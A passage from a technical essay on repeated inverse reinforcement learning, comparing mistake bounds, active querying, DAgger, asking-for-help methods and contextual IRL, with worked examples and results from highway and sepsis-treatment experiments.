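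If the impatience were known, a learner could allow for it. Inferring it from behaviour alone is much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a person's behaviour does not determine how much of it comes from their reward and how much from their way of planning, and that preferring simple explanations is not enough to resolve the ambiguity. For example, someone who always takes the best action for a reward acts exactly like someone who always takes the worst action for the opposite reward. Watching them in more environments doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment.

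The known task reward in repeated IRL rules out this example. If the person got everything backwards, they would also avoid the goals of their tasks, and the learner could see that they don't. But knowing the task reward R can't rule out a person who pursues R properly and gets only θ* backwards. To exclude that, the learner needs an assumption about how people plan. Amin and colleagues assume that people plan perfectly.

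Models that allow for noise in the expert's choices are more realistic, but they are still assumptions. Skalse and Abate work out how far an expert can depart from each of the standard models before the learner infers the wrong reward. Recent work on online learning, including Kitaoka's, still assumes that the expert chooses optimally. Real experts' choices may be far from optimal. When Belogolovsky and colleagues prepared hospital records on the treatment of sepsis, they noticed that the clinicians' behaviour was random with respect to some of the patients' measurements.

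### Who starts the exchange

In repeated IRL, the expert only reacts to the learner's proposals and never has to answer hypothetical questions. However, the learner can't ask for help, even when it has almost no information about what to do.

**Questions from the learner.** In active IRL, the learner picks a state and asks the expert what to do there. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Melo and Lopes, traces this approach to a 2009 paper by Lopes and colleagues, whose learner asked about the states where it was least certain of the right action. Melo and Lopes start from a finite list of candidate rewards, each with a probability. The learner usually asks about the state where the candidates disagree most. If the candidates mostly agree everywhere, it looks for two similar states with different recommended actions and asks about one of them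 at random. It then updates the probabilities, allowing for the chance that the expert's answer was wrong.

Melo and Lopes prove that the chance of settling on the wrong candidate falls exponentially with the number of questions. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and two actions, and the expert is right 90 per cent of the time. The learner has to overestimate the expert's error rate, so suppose it assumes the expert is right only 80 per cent of the time. About 100 questions then give a 95 per cent chance of finding the right candidate, if sufficiently informative questions are always available. The theorem also requires each candidate to have a single best action in every state, and the states to be related in a way that makes good questions possible.

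Occasional errors therefore do much less harm here than in the ellipsoid algorithm. But the true reward has to be on the list, and the list can't be too broad. If it includes a reward for every conceivable policy, an answer about one state reveals nothing about any other, and choosing the questions carefully hardly helps. Melo and Lopes also cite studies in which untrained people often gave robots ambiguous feedback. Some people, for example, gave rewards to guide the robot's next action instead of judging its last one.

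In DAgger, an imitation learning method, the learner acts and the expert labels each state it visits with the right action. A learner that only copies demonstrations tends to fail once a small error takes it to a state the expert never visited, and DAgger provides labels for those states. It guarantees a bound on the learner's regret. It doesn't infer a reward, so it would need new labels if the task reward or the transition probabilities changed. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) object in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that DAgger needs constant input from the expert.

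Pan and colleagues' own method is closer to repeated IRL. The expert first demonstrates the whole task once or twice and divides it into stages, such as the points a car has to pass through on its way into a narrow parking space. The learner then attempts each stage, and the expert demonstrates only the stages where the learner fails. The learner also uses its failures as examples of what to avoid. In path-planning tests, the method needed a fraction of the demonstrations that ordinary IRL did. Pan and colleagues did not bound the number of failures.

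Walsh and colleagues had already connected apprenticeship learning to mistake bounds in 2010. In their protocol, a teacher provides a trace of better behaviour when the learner's attempt falls short, and the number of traces is limited. The traces show rewards as well as transitions, so the learner mainly has to learn how its environment works. Amin and colleagues' learner, by contrast, knows the environment and has to infer part of the reward.

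| Method | What the expert provides | When | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated IRL | A verdict on each task, and an optimal policy after a mistake | After the learner's proposal | Limited number of mistakes |
| Melo and Lopes | The right action in one state, possibly with errors | When the learner asks | Probability of a wrong reward falls exponentially |
| DAgger | The right action in the states the learner visits | Throughout training | Limited regret, but no reward |
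| Pan and colleagues | Full demonstrations and subgoals, then parts of the task | At the start, then after failures | None, experiments only |
| Walsh and colleagues | A better trace, including rewards | After a poor attempt | Limited number of traces |

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Even if the learner makes at most 80 mistakes, one of them could kill somebody. A person who examines each policy in advance can prevent such a mistake. In the version with trajectories, the person objects only after the learner has acted, when the car may already have hit a pedestrian.

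Even a person who checks every plan beforehand may approve one that could prove fatal, because they judge plans by average value. Suppose a plan has a one in twenty chance of ending permanently in the worst possible state, with a reward of −1, and is otherwise as good as the best plan, which is worth 0. Its average value is at most 0.05 below the best plan's, so a person with a tolerance of 0.1 approves it.

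The tolerance therefore has to suit the worst outcome as well as ordinary ones. Every entry of θ* lies between −1 and 1, so if hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as scratching a bumper, the penalty for the scratch is at most 0.001. A tolerance that strict is practical when the person reveals exact occupancies, since the centroid learner's limit on corrections with ten unknowns rises only from 80 to 181. But with sampled trajectories, the number of corrections grows at least ten-thousandfold.

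*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. Most online algorithms try everything and see what works, which is safe only if actions have no lasting effects or the learner can always recover from them. The paper defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and proposes giving the learner a supervisor it can ask before acting.

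*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner in an unknown environment where some actions are irreversible and there may be infinitely many states. The learner can ask a mentor for help and apply the answer to similar states. Under standard assumptions from online learning, both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the number of questions grew like the square root of the number of steps, for example, the learner would ask about 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. The questions become rarer but may never stop, whereas the number of demonstrations in repeated IRL has a fixed limit.

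The ellipsoid algorithm already contains what a learner would need to decide when to ask. If it is considering policy x, the most that it could lose relative to another policy x′, under any reward in the ellipsoid, is

(c + R) · (x′ − x) + √( (x′ − x)ᵀ Q (x′ − x) ).

If the possible loss is no more than ε relative to every alternative, the learner can act without asking. After its two mistakes in the park, the robot estimated a slightly positive reward for grass and was about to walk across it. The formula gives a possible loss of 1.29 relative to the empty path, which can be lowered to 1 because no reward is below −1. The robot would therefore have asked, and avoided a loss of 0.2. Checking every alternative is easy with two routes, but harder than ordinary planning when there are a trillion policies.

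Asking first also takes more of the expert's time. Suppose there is one unknown, and each task has the robot spend either all its time in the crowd or none. A robot that acts first makes at most four mistakes at a tolerance of 0.1, because each mistake halves the range of possible rewards. A robot that asks whenever it could lose more than 0.1 makes no mistakes, but a worst-case sequence of tasks can lead it to ask up to 18 questions. In those tasks its plan is already right, and each answer removes just over 0.1 from the end of the range. With more unknowns the difference can be much larger, because cutting a thin slice from the edge of a high-dimensional region removes hardly any of its volume.

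The test also depends on the earlier demonstrations being correct. If a wrong demonstration has caused the ellipsoid to exclude θ*, the robot may calculate that it can't lose more than ε and act without asking.

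## Comparison with learning from a fixed set of demonstrations

With a fixed set of demonstrations, the expert finishes before the learner starts. An expert could record a hundred good drives and leave, and nobody would correct the learner if it misinterpreted them. In repeated IRL, the expert stays involved, which changes how much work the expert must do and what kind of guarantee is possible.

| | Fixed demonstration set | Repeated IRL |
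|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Chosen beforehand | Any sequence, even an adversary's |
| Demonstrations | One or more for every task in the set | One after each mistake |
| Expert's other work | None | A verdict on every proposal |
| Typical guarantee | Small average loss on tasks like those in the set | Limited total number of mistakes |
| Errors in later tasks | Nobody corrects them | Each one leads to a demonstration |

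Amin and colleagues note that most earlier work on IRL used data from a single environment. They mention a 2006 paper by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich that used several, but these were fixed in advance. Amin and colleagues see the goal of all this work as mimicking good behaviour in the environments presented, not generalising to new tasks. That contrast is a little too sharp, because a learner can plan for a new task using a reward it inferred from a fixed set, though usually without a guarantee for tasks unlike those in the set.

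### Demonstrations and verdicts

An example with one unknown shows how the expert's attention helps. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know the reward for crowds, which lies between −1 and 1. In each task it can spend all its time in a crowd or none, and the task reward for crowds, R, is a random number in the same range. A demonstration then shows whether the unknown reward is above or below −R.

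After n random demonstrations, the rewards that fit all of them span a range of about 4/(n + 1) on average, unless the true reward is close to −1 or 1. At a tolerance of 0.1, the robot needs a range of at most 0.2, so that the midpoint is within 0.1 of the true reward. In repeated IRL, each mistake at least halves the range.

| Tolerance | Random demonstrations needed, on average | Most demonstrations in repeated IRL |
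|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 19 | 4 |
| 0.01 | About 199 | 7 |

Most of the random demonstrations are for tasks the robot would have got right anyway. In repeated IRL, the robot errs only when −R lies between its guess and the true reward, so the tasks it gets wrong are the informative ones.

The expert still has to check the tasks that need no demonstration. As the agent's guess at the reward function improves, fewer tasks expose its remaining error. With random tasks and a tolerance of 0.01, the expert may have to check a few hundred proposals before the last mistake appears. Repeated IRL saves demonstrations by using verdicts instead, so its advantage depends on how much quicker a verdict is. If a demonstration takes ten minutes and a verdict ten seconds, 10,000 verdicts take as long as 167 demonstrations.

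A fixed set of demonstrations is also easier to reuse. It can come from records that people made for another purpose, and researchers can analyse it again with a better method or different features. They can also reuse the demonstrations from repeated IRL, since each one shows an optimal policy regardless of what the learner proposed. But these demonstrations come only from tasks that one learner got wrong, so they are a biased sample for any method that averages over tasks.

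### An average loss or a total number of mistakes

A typical guarantee for a fixed set of demonstrations assumes that the tasks come from a probability distribution. With enough of them, the learner's average loss on a new task from that distribution is at most ε. An average loss of 0.1 allows a loss of 1 on one task in ten. If the distribution changes, the guarantee no longer applies.

The mistake bound doesn't require a distribution over tasks, but it also doesn't give the probability that the learner will err in the next task. With a fixed set, we count every demonstration the learner receives before it acts, while in repeated IRL we count only the tasks that go wrong, however many others the expert approves in between. Belogolovsky and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of result can't be compared directly.

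If the tasks in repeated IRL also come from a fixed distribution, the mistake bound gives a guarantee about new tasks. With ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, the centroid learner makes at most 80 mistakes, so it has at most 81 different guesses. A guess that errs in more than one task in a hundred passes n checks in a row with a probability of at most 0.99ⁿ. The probability that at least one such guess does so is at most 81 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 736.

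The expert can therefore stop checking after 736 approvals in a row. The chance of stopping on a guess that errs in more than one task in a hundred is then at most 5 per cent. This takes about 60,000 checks in the worst case, whereas against an adversary the checking may never end. If the robot moves to a different park, the expert has to start again.

Running a repeated learner on a fixed set of demonstrations is harder than the reverse. The set contains the right behaviour for each task, so the learner can see when its own plan differs, but it can't tell whether its plan is worse by more than ε. Amin and colleagues' proof uses that information every time the learner cuts away candidate reward functions.

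### Contextual inverse reinforcement learning

Belogolovsky and colleagues developed the main extension of repeated IRL, and compared the ellipsoid algorithm with methods that also work on fixed sets. They were interested in personalised medicine, where the right treatment goal may depend on a patient's age or weight. With the matrix W that converts a context into feature weights, the reward in state s is

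cᵀ W φ(s),

where c now stands for the d context variables and φ(s) for the state's k features, so W has d·k unknown entries.

Each row of W holds the feature weights for one pure context. If the weight on speed is −0.4 in the row for buses and −0.1 in the row for ambulances, a vehicle with the context (0.5, 0.5) gets the average, −0.25. Someone who has seen the right behaviour for several contexts may then be able to work out the right behaviour for one in between.

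The ellipsoid algorithm's bound on the number of mistakes becomes

2dk(dk + 1) · ln( 4k√(dk) / ((1 − γ)ε) ),

which is of order d²k² log(dk/((1 − γ)ε)). The factor k/(1 − γ) inside the logarithm comes from Belogolovsky and colleagues' unnormalised values.

Amin and colleagues' version with features already covers this case, because we can treat each product of a context variable and a feature as a feature itself. The reward is then a weighted sum of d·k known features with constant weights. Belogolovsky and colleagues add alternative methods and some experiments.

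**Descent methods.** The rival methods look for a matrix W that minimises a loss:

Loss(W) = average over contexts of cᵀW · (μ_learner − μ_expert).

The vectors μ are the feature expectations of the two policies, and the learner's policy is the best one for W. The loss measures how much better the learner's policy would be than the expert's if W were correct. It is never negative, and it is zero for the true matrix. It is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum.

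The simplest method is projected subgradient descent. It takes one context at a time, adds a small multiple of the outer product of c and μ_expert − μ_learner to W, then shrinks W if its length exceeds 1. For example, if the vehicle is an ambulance and the expert spends more time on the road than the learner, the weight on staying on the road goes up in the ambulance row of W. The ellipsoid algorithm uses the same difference between the two policies to make a cut.

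A second method, exponential weights, multiplies the entries of W instead of adding to them. It requires the entries to be non-negative and sum to 1. A third, evolution strategies, tries small random changes to W and moves in the directions that lower the loss.

The orders of the guarantees are as follows, leaving out logarithms in the last column.

| Method | With exact feature expectations | With sampled trajectories |
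|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | d²k² log(dk/((1 − γ)ε)) | d²k⁴/((1 − γ)²ε²) |
| Projected subgradient | dk/((1 − γ)²ε²) | The same |
| Exponential weights | log(dk)/((1 − γ)²ε²) | The same |
| Evolution strategies | (dk)³/((1 − γ)²ε²) | Also proportional to 1/ε² |

The ellipsoid algorithm's advantage at strict tolerances disappears when the expert provides only trajectories. The descent methods can handle noisy trajectories because random errors in the steps tend to cancel out, though cutting each trajectory short adds a small error.

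The first row limits the number of mistakes, while the other rows give the number of demonstrations after which Loss(W) is at most ε. A low loss means that the expert's behaviour is nearly optimal under W. By itself, it doesn't mean that the learner's behaviour is nearly optimal under the true matrix. A matrix of zeros has a loss of 0 and says nothing about what to do. (In the highway test, the evolution strategies rescale W to a fixed length, which excludes this matrix.)

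### Small steps in the repeated protocol

We can compare the two approaches fairly by running a descent method in the repeated protocol and counting its mistakes. Return to Amin and colleagues' notation, where c is the learner's guess, d is the number of unknowns, and x and x\* are the vectors of the learner's policy and the optimal one. After each mistake, the learner moves its guess to

c + η(x\* − x),

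where η is a small step size, and then moves any entry that is outside the range from −1 to 1 back to the nearest end. Before that correction, which can only bring the guess closer to θ\*, the squared distance between the two changes by

−2η (θ\* − c) · (x\* − x) + η² ‖x\* − x‖².

As in the ellipsoid proof, (θ\* − c) · (x\* − x) is greater than ε after a mistake. For state occupancies, ‖x\* − x‖² is at most 2 because their entries are never negative and sum to at most 1. With η = ε/2, each mistake therefore reduces the squared distance from c to θ\* by more than ε²/2. If the learner starts from zero, this squared distance is initially at most d, so the learner makes fewer than 2d/ε² mistakes.

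| Unknowns | Tolerance | Limit for small steps | Limit for the ellipsoid | Limit for the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,065 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 200,000 | 1,571 | 130 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 20,000 | 121,000 | 804 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2,000,000 | 168,000 | 1,306 |

Small steps have a lower limit than the ellipsoid algorithm when there are many unknowns and the tolerance is loose, but a higher limit when the tolerance is strict. The centroid learner has the lowest limit in every row but needs more computation for each update.

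Small steps are a major advantage when the expert demonstrates only trajectories. A single unrepresentative demonstration moves the guess only slightly, so the learner can take a step after every correction. The squared distance still falls on average, so the same argument limits the expected number of corrections. With ten unknowns, a tolerance of 0.1, γ = 0.9 and demonstrations of 48 steps, the limit is about 2,600.

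The corresponding limit for Amin and colleagues' batch algorithm was 409 million. That limit holds with 95 per cent probability, whereas 2,600 is a limit on the average. A count that averages at most 2,600 has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding twenty times that number, so the comparable limit for small steps is about 53,000. The trajectory version of repeated IRL is therefore much less demanding than Amin and colleagues' theorem suggests, provided the learner doesn't wait for large batches of corrections.

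### The highway test

Belogolovsky and colleagues tested repeated IRL directly in a highway simulation, where the ellipsoid algorithm needed more demonstrations than the two descent methods. The simulation had 1,531 states. The car chose its speed in one state, and the other 1,530 combined 17 positions of the car, three speeds, three lanes for a slower car ahead, and ten positions of that car along the road. The learner could steer left or right and leave the road to avoid a collision.

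The unknown matrix was

| | Speed | No collision | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First context variable** | −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Second context variable** | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| **Third context variable** | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |

before rescaling. Belogolovsky and colleagues chose it so that different contexts would call for different behaviour. They drew the contexts at random, averaged the results over five sequences, and tested what each method had learned on 80 contexts it had not seen. They show the number of demonstrations only as curves on a graph.

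An early version of the experiment used a tolerance of 0.001. With that tolerance and γ = 0.9, the ellipsoid algorithm makes at most about 2,300 mistakes for nine unknowns, while the guarantee for projected subgradient descent requires more than seven billion demonstrations. Projected subgradient descent did better in the experiment, so at least its guarantee must be far too pessimistic for a problem like this one.

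The test favoured the descent methods in several ways. After each new demonstration, projected subgradient descent went through all the stored demonstrations 40 times, and the evolution strategies did so 50 times. With 20 stored demonstrations, 40 passes require solving at least 800 planning problems before the next task. The descent methods thus used computation to save the expert's time, which is often worthwhile.

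The descent methods were also tuned. Projected subgradient descent needed an initial step size and two rates for shrinking the steps, one within each round of training and one after each demonstration. The evolution strategies needed similar settings, plus the size and number of the random changes. The ellipsoid algorithm has nothing to tune. In a simulation, researchers can repeat the experiment until the settings work. An assistant that learns from one person gets only one sequence of tasks, and bad settings would require extra demonstrations from that person.

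A fairer test would let both kinds of method reuse their data. The ellipsoid learner could replan its old tasks whenever its guess changes. If a new plan differs from the old demonstration, the demonstrated policy is still at least as good under θ\*, so a cut through the centre wouldn't remove θ\*. But it might remove part of the box around θ\*, because the new plan may lose less than ε.

The remedy is a shallow cut, which passes beyond the centre and removes less than half of the ellipsoid. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* uses cuts of this kind. Here, the learner would keep every θ for which

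(θ − c) · (x\* − x) ≥ −ε.

This protects the whole box. The new ellipsoid is smaller than the old one only if the old one extends far enough in the direction of the cut, that is, if √((x\* − x)ᵀ Q (x\* − x)) > d·ε. Old demonstrations would therefore help most at the beginning, when the ellipsoid is large. The mistake bound would still hold, and the extra cuts would take none of the expert's time.

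The ellipsoid algorithm itself is another possible reason for the result. Belogolovsky and colleagues noted in the early version that its bound is well above Amin and colleagues' lower bound, and asked how few demonstrations are necessary. For the highway problem, a centroid learner would make at most about 230 mistakes, a tenth of the ellipsoid algorithm's limit. Belogolovsky and colleagues didn't test one, so the experiment is better evidence about the ellipsoid algorithm than about the protocol of demonstrating only after mistakes.

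The early version also included a test with a fixed training set, in which the ellipsoid algorithm made a cut for every demonstration, as if the tolerance were zero. Belogolovsky and colleagues concluded that the descent methods suit this setting but the ellipsoid algorithm doesn't. This fits the theory, since the mistake bound grows without limit as the tolerance approaches zero.

In another early test, the true reward was nonlinear. It used one set of weights when any context variable was at least 0.55 and another set otherwise, a rule that no matrix W can represent. The ellipsoid algorithm's total loss kept growing at a steady rate, and it needed a demonstration in nearly every task. Evolution strategies with a small neural network in place of W came close to optimal behaviour. The network had no theoretical guarantee, but the ellipsoid algorithm's guarantee didn't apply here either, because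 its main assumption was false.

### Treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and doctors must repeatedly decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For the early version of their paper, Belogolovsky and colleagues built a simulator from the records of 5,366 courses of treatment. The context had eight variables, such as age and gender, and each state had 42 features, so W had 336 entries.

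They ran the ellipsoid algorithm and the evolution strategies for 1,000 simulated patients with a tolerance of 0.0005. All the methods learned to treat new patients well, but the evolution strategies again needed far fewer demonstrations. The ellipsoid algorithm's bound is above 3.5 million mistakes for this problem, whatever the discount factor, so it couldn't have predicted success within 1,000 patients. (The ellipsoid algorithm had another role in this experiment. Belogolovsky and colleagues ran it on the hospital data to produce the matrix that served as the truth in the simulator.)

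No method matched the simulated expert's choice of treatment in more than 89 per cent of the states, even when the treatment the method chose had a high value. Several treatments can be almost equally good, so the share of matching actions is a poor measure of a learned reward.

In the final version, Belogolovsky and colleagues dropped the ellipsoid algorithm from the sepsis study, explaining that they had eliminated the inefficient methods as they moved towards real applications. They kept projected subgradient descent, whose relative value fell by less than half a percentage point when they gave it 40-step trajectories instead of exact feature expectations.

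Belogolovsky and colleagues also compared their method with behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to copy the expert's actions without inferring a reward. With a fixed set of demonstrations, the network copied the treatments of the patients in the set almost perfectly but did badly with new patients until the set was large. They explain the difference by noting that the reward changes gradually with the context, such as a patient's age, while the best treatment can switch suddenly from one option to another.

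A learned reward normally requires new planning for every patient. Belogolovsky and colleagues tried a shortcut called generalised policy improvement. The learner stores the best policies for earlier contexts and evaluates each under the new patient's reward. In every state, it then takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. The possible loss is proportional to the distance between the new context and the nearest stored one. In the simulator, the shortcut did about as well as planning from scratch. It could also reduce the planning that repeated IRL requires in every task.

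The last experiment used 14,591 courses of treatment from real patients, with one decision about vasopressor dose every four hours. Nobody knows the true reward for these patients, so Belogolovsky and colleagues could measure only how often each method's choice among five dose ranges matched the clinicians' choice for patients outside its training data.

| Method | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|
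| Contextual IRL with a neural network | 83.7% |
| Behavioural cloning | 73.1% |
| Contextual IRL with a matrix W | 45.2% |

In earlier work by Lee and colleagues on similar data, two methods had reached 80 and 79 per cent. Belogolovsky and colleagues take their result as a sign that doctors adapt treatment to the patient. The comparison supports this only indirectly, because the cloning network also took each patient's context as input. Agreement is also a weak measure here for the same reason as in the simulator, and it doesn't show that patients would have done better.

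The low figure for the matrix W matters most for repeated IRL, because the ellipsoid algorithm assumes a reward of this linear form. The size of W would also have been a problem. With seven context variables and 5,005 features, W has 35,035 entries, so the matrix that describes the ellipsoid would have about 1.2 billion.

A better algorithm could not have followed the repeated protocol with these data, because the records show only what clinicians did for past patients. Those clinicians never saw the learner's proposals, so they couldn't say which were clearly worse. Testing repeated IRL in a hospital would require clinicians to review the learner's plan for each new patient before anyone acted on it.
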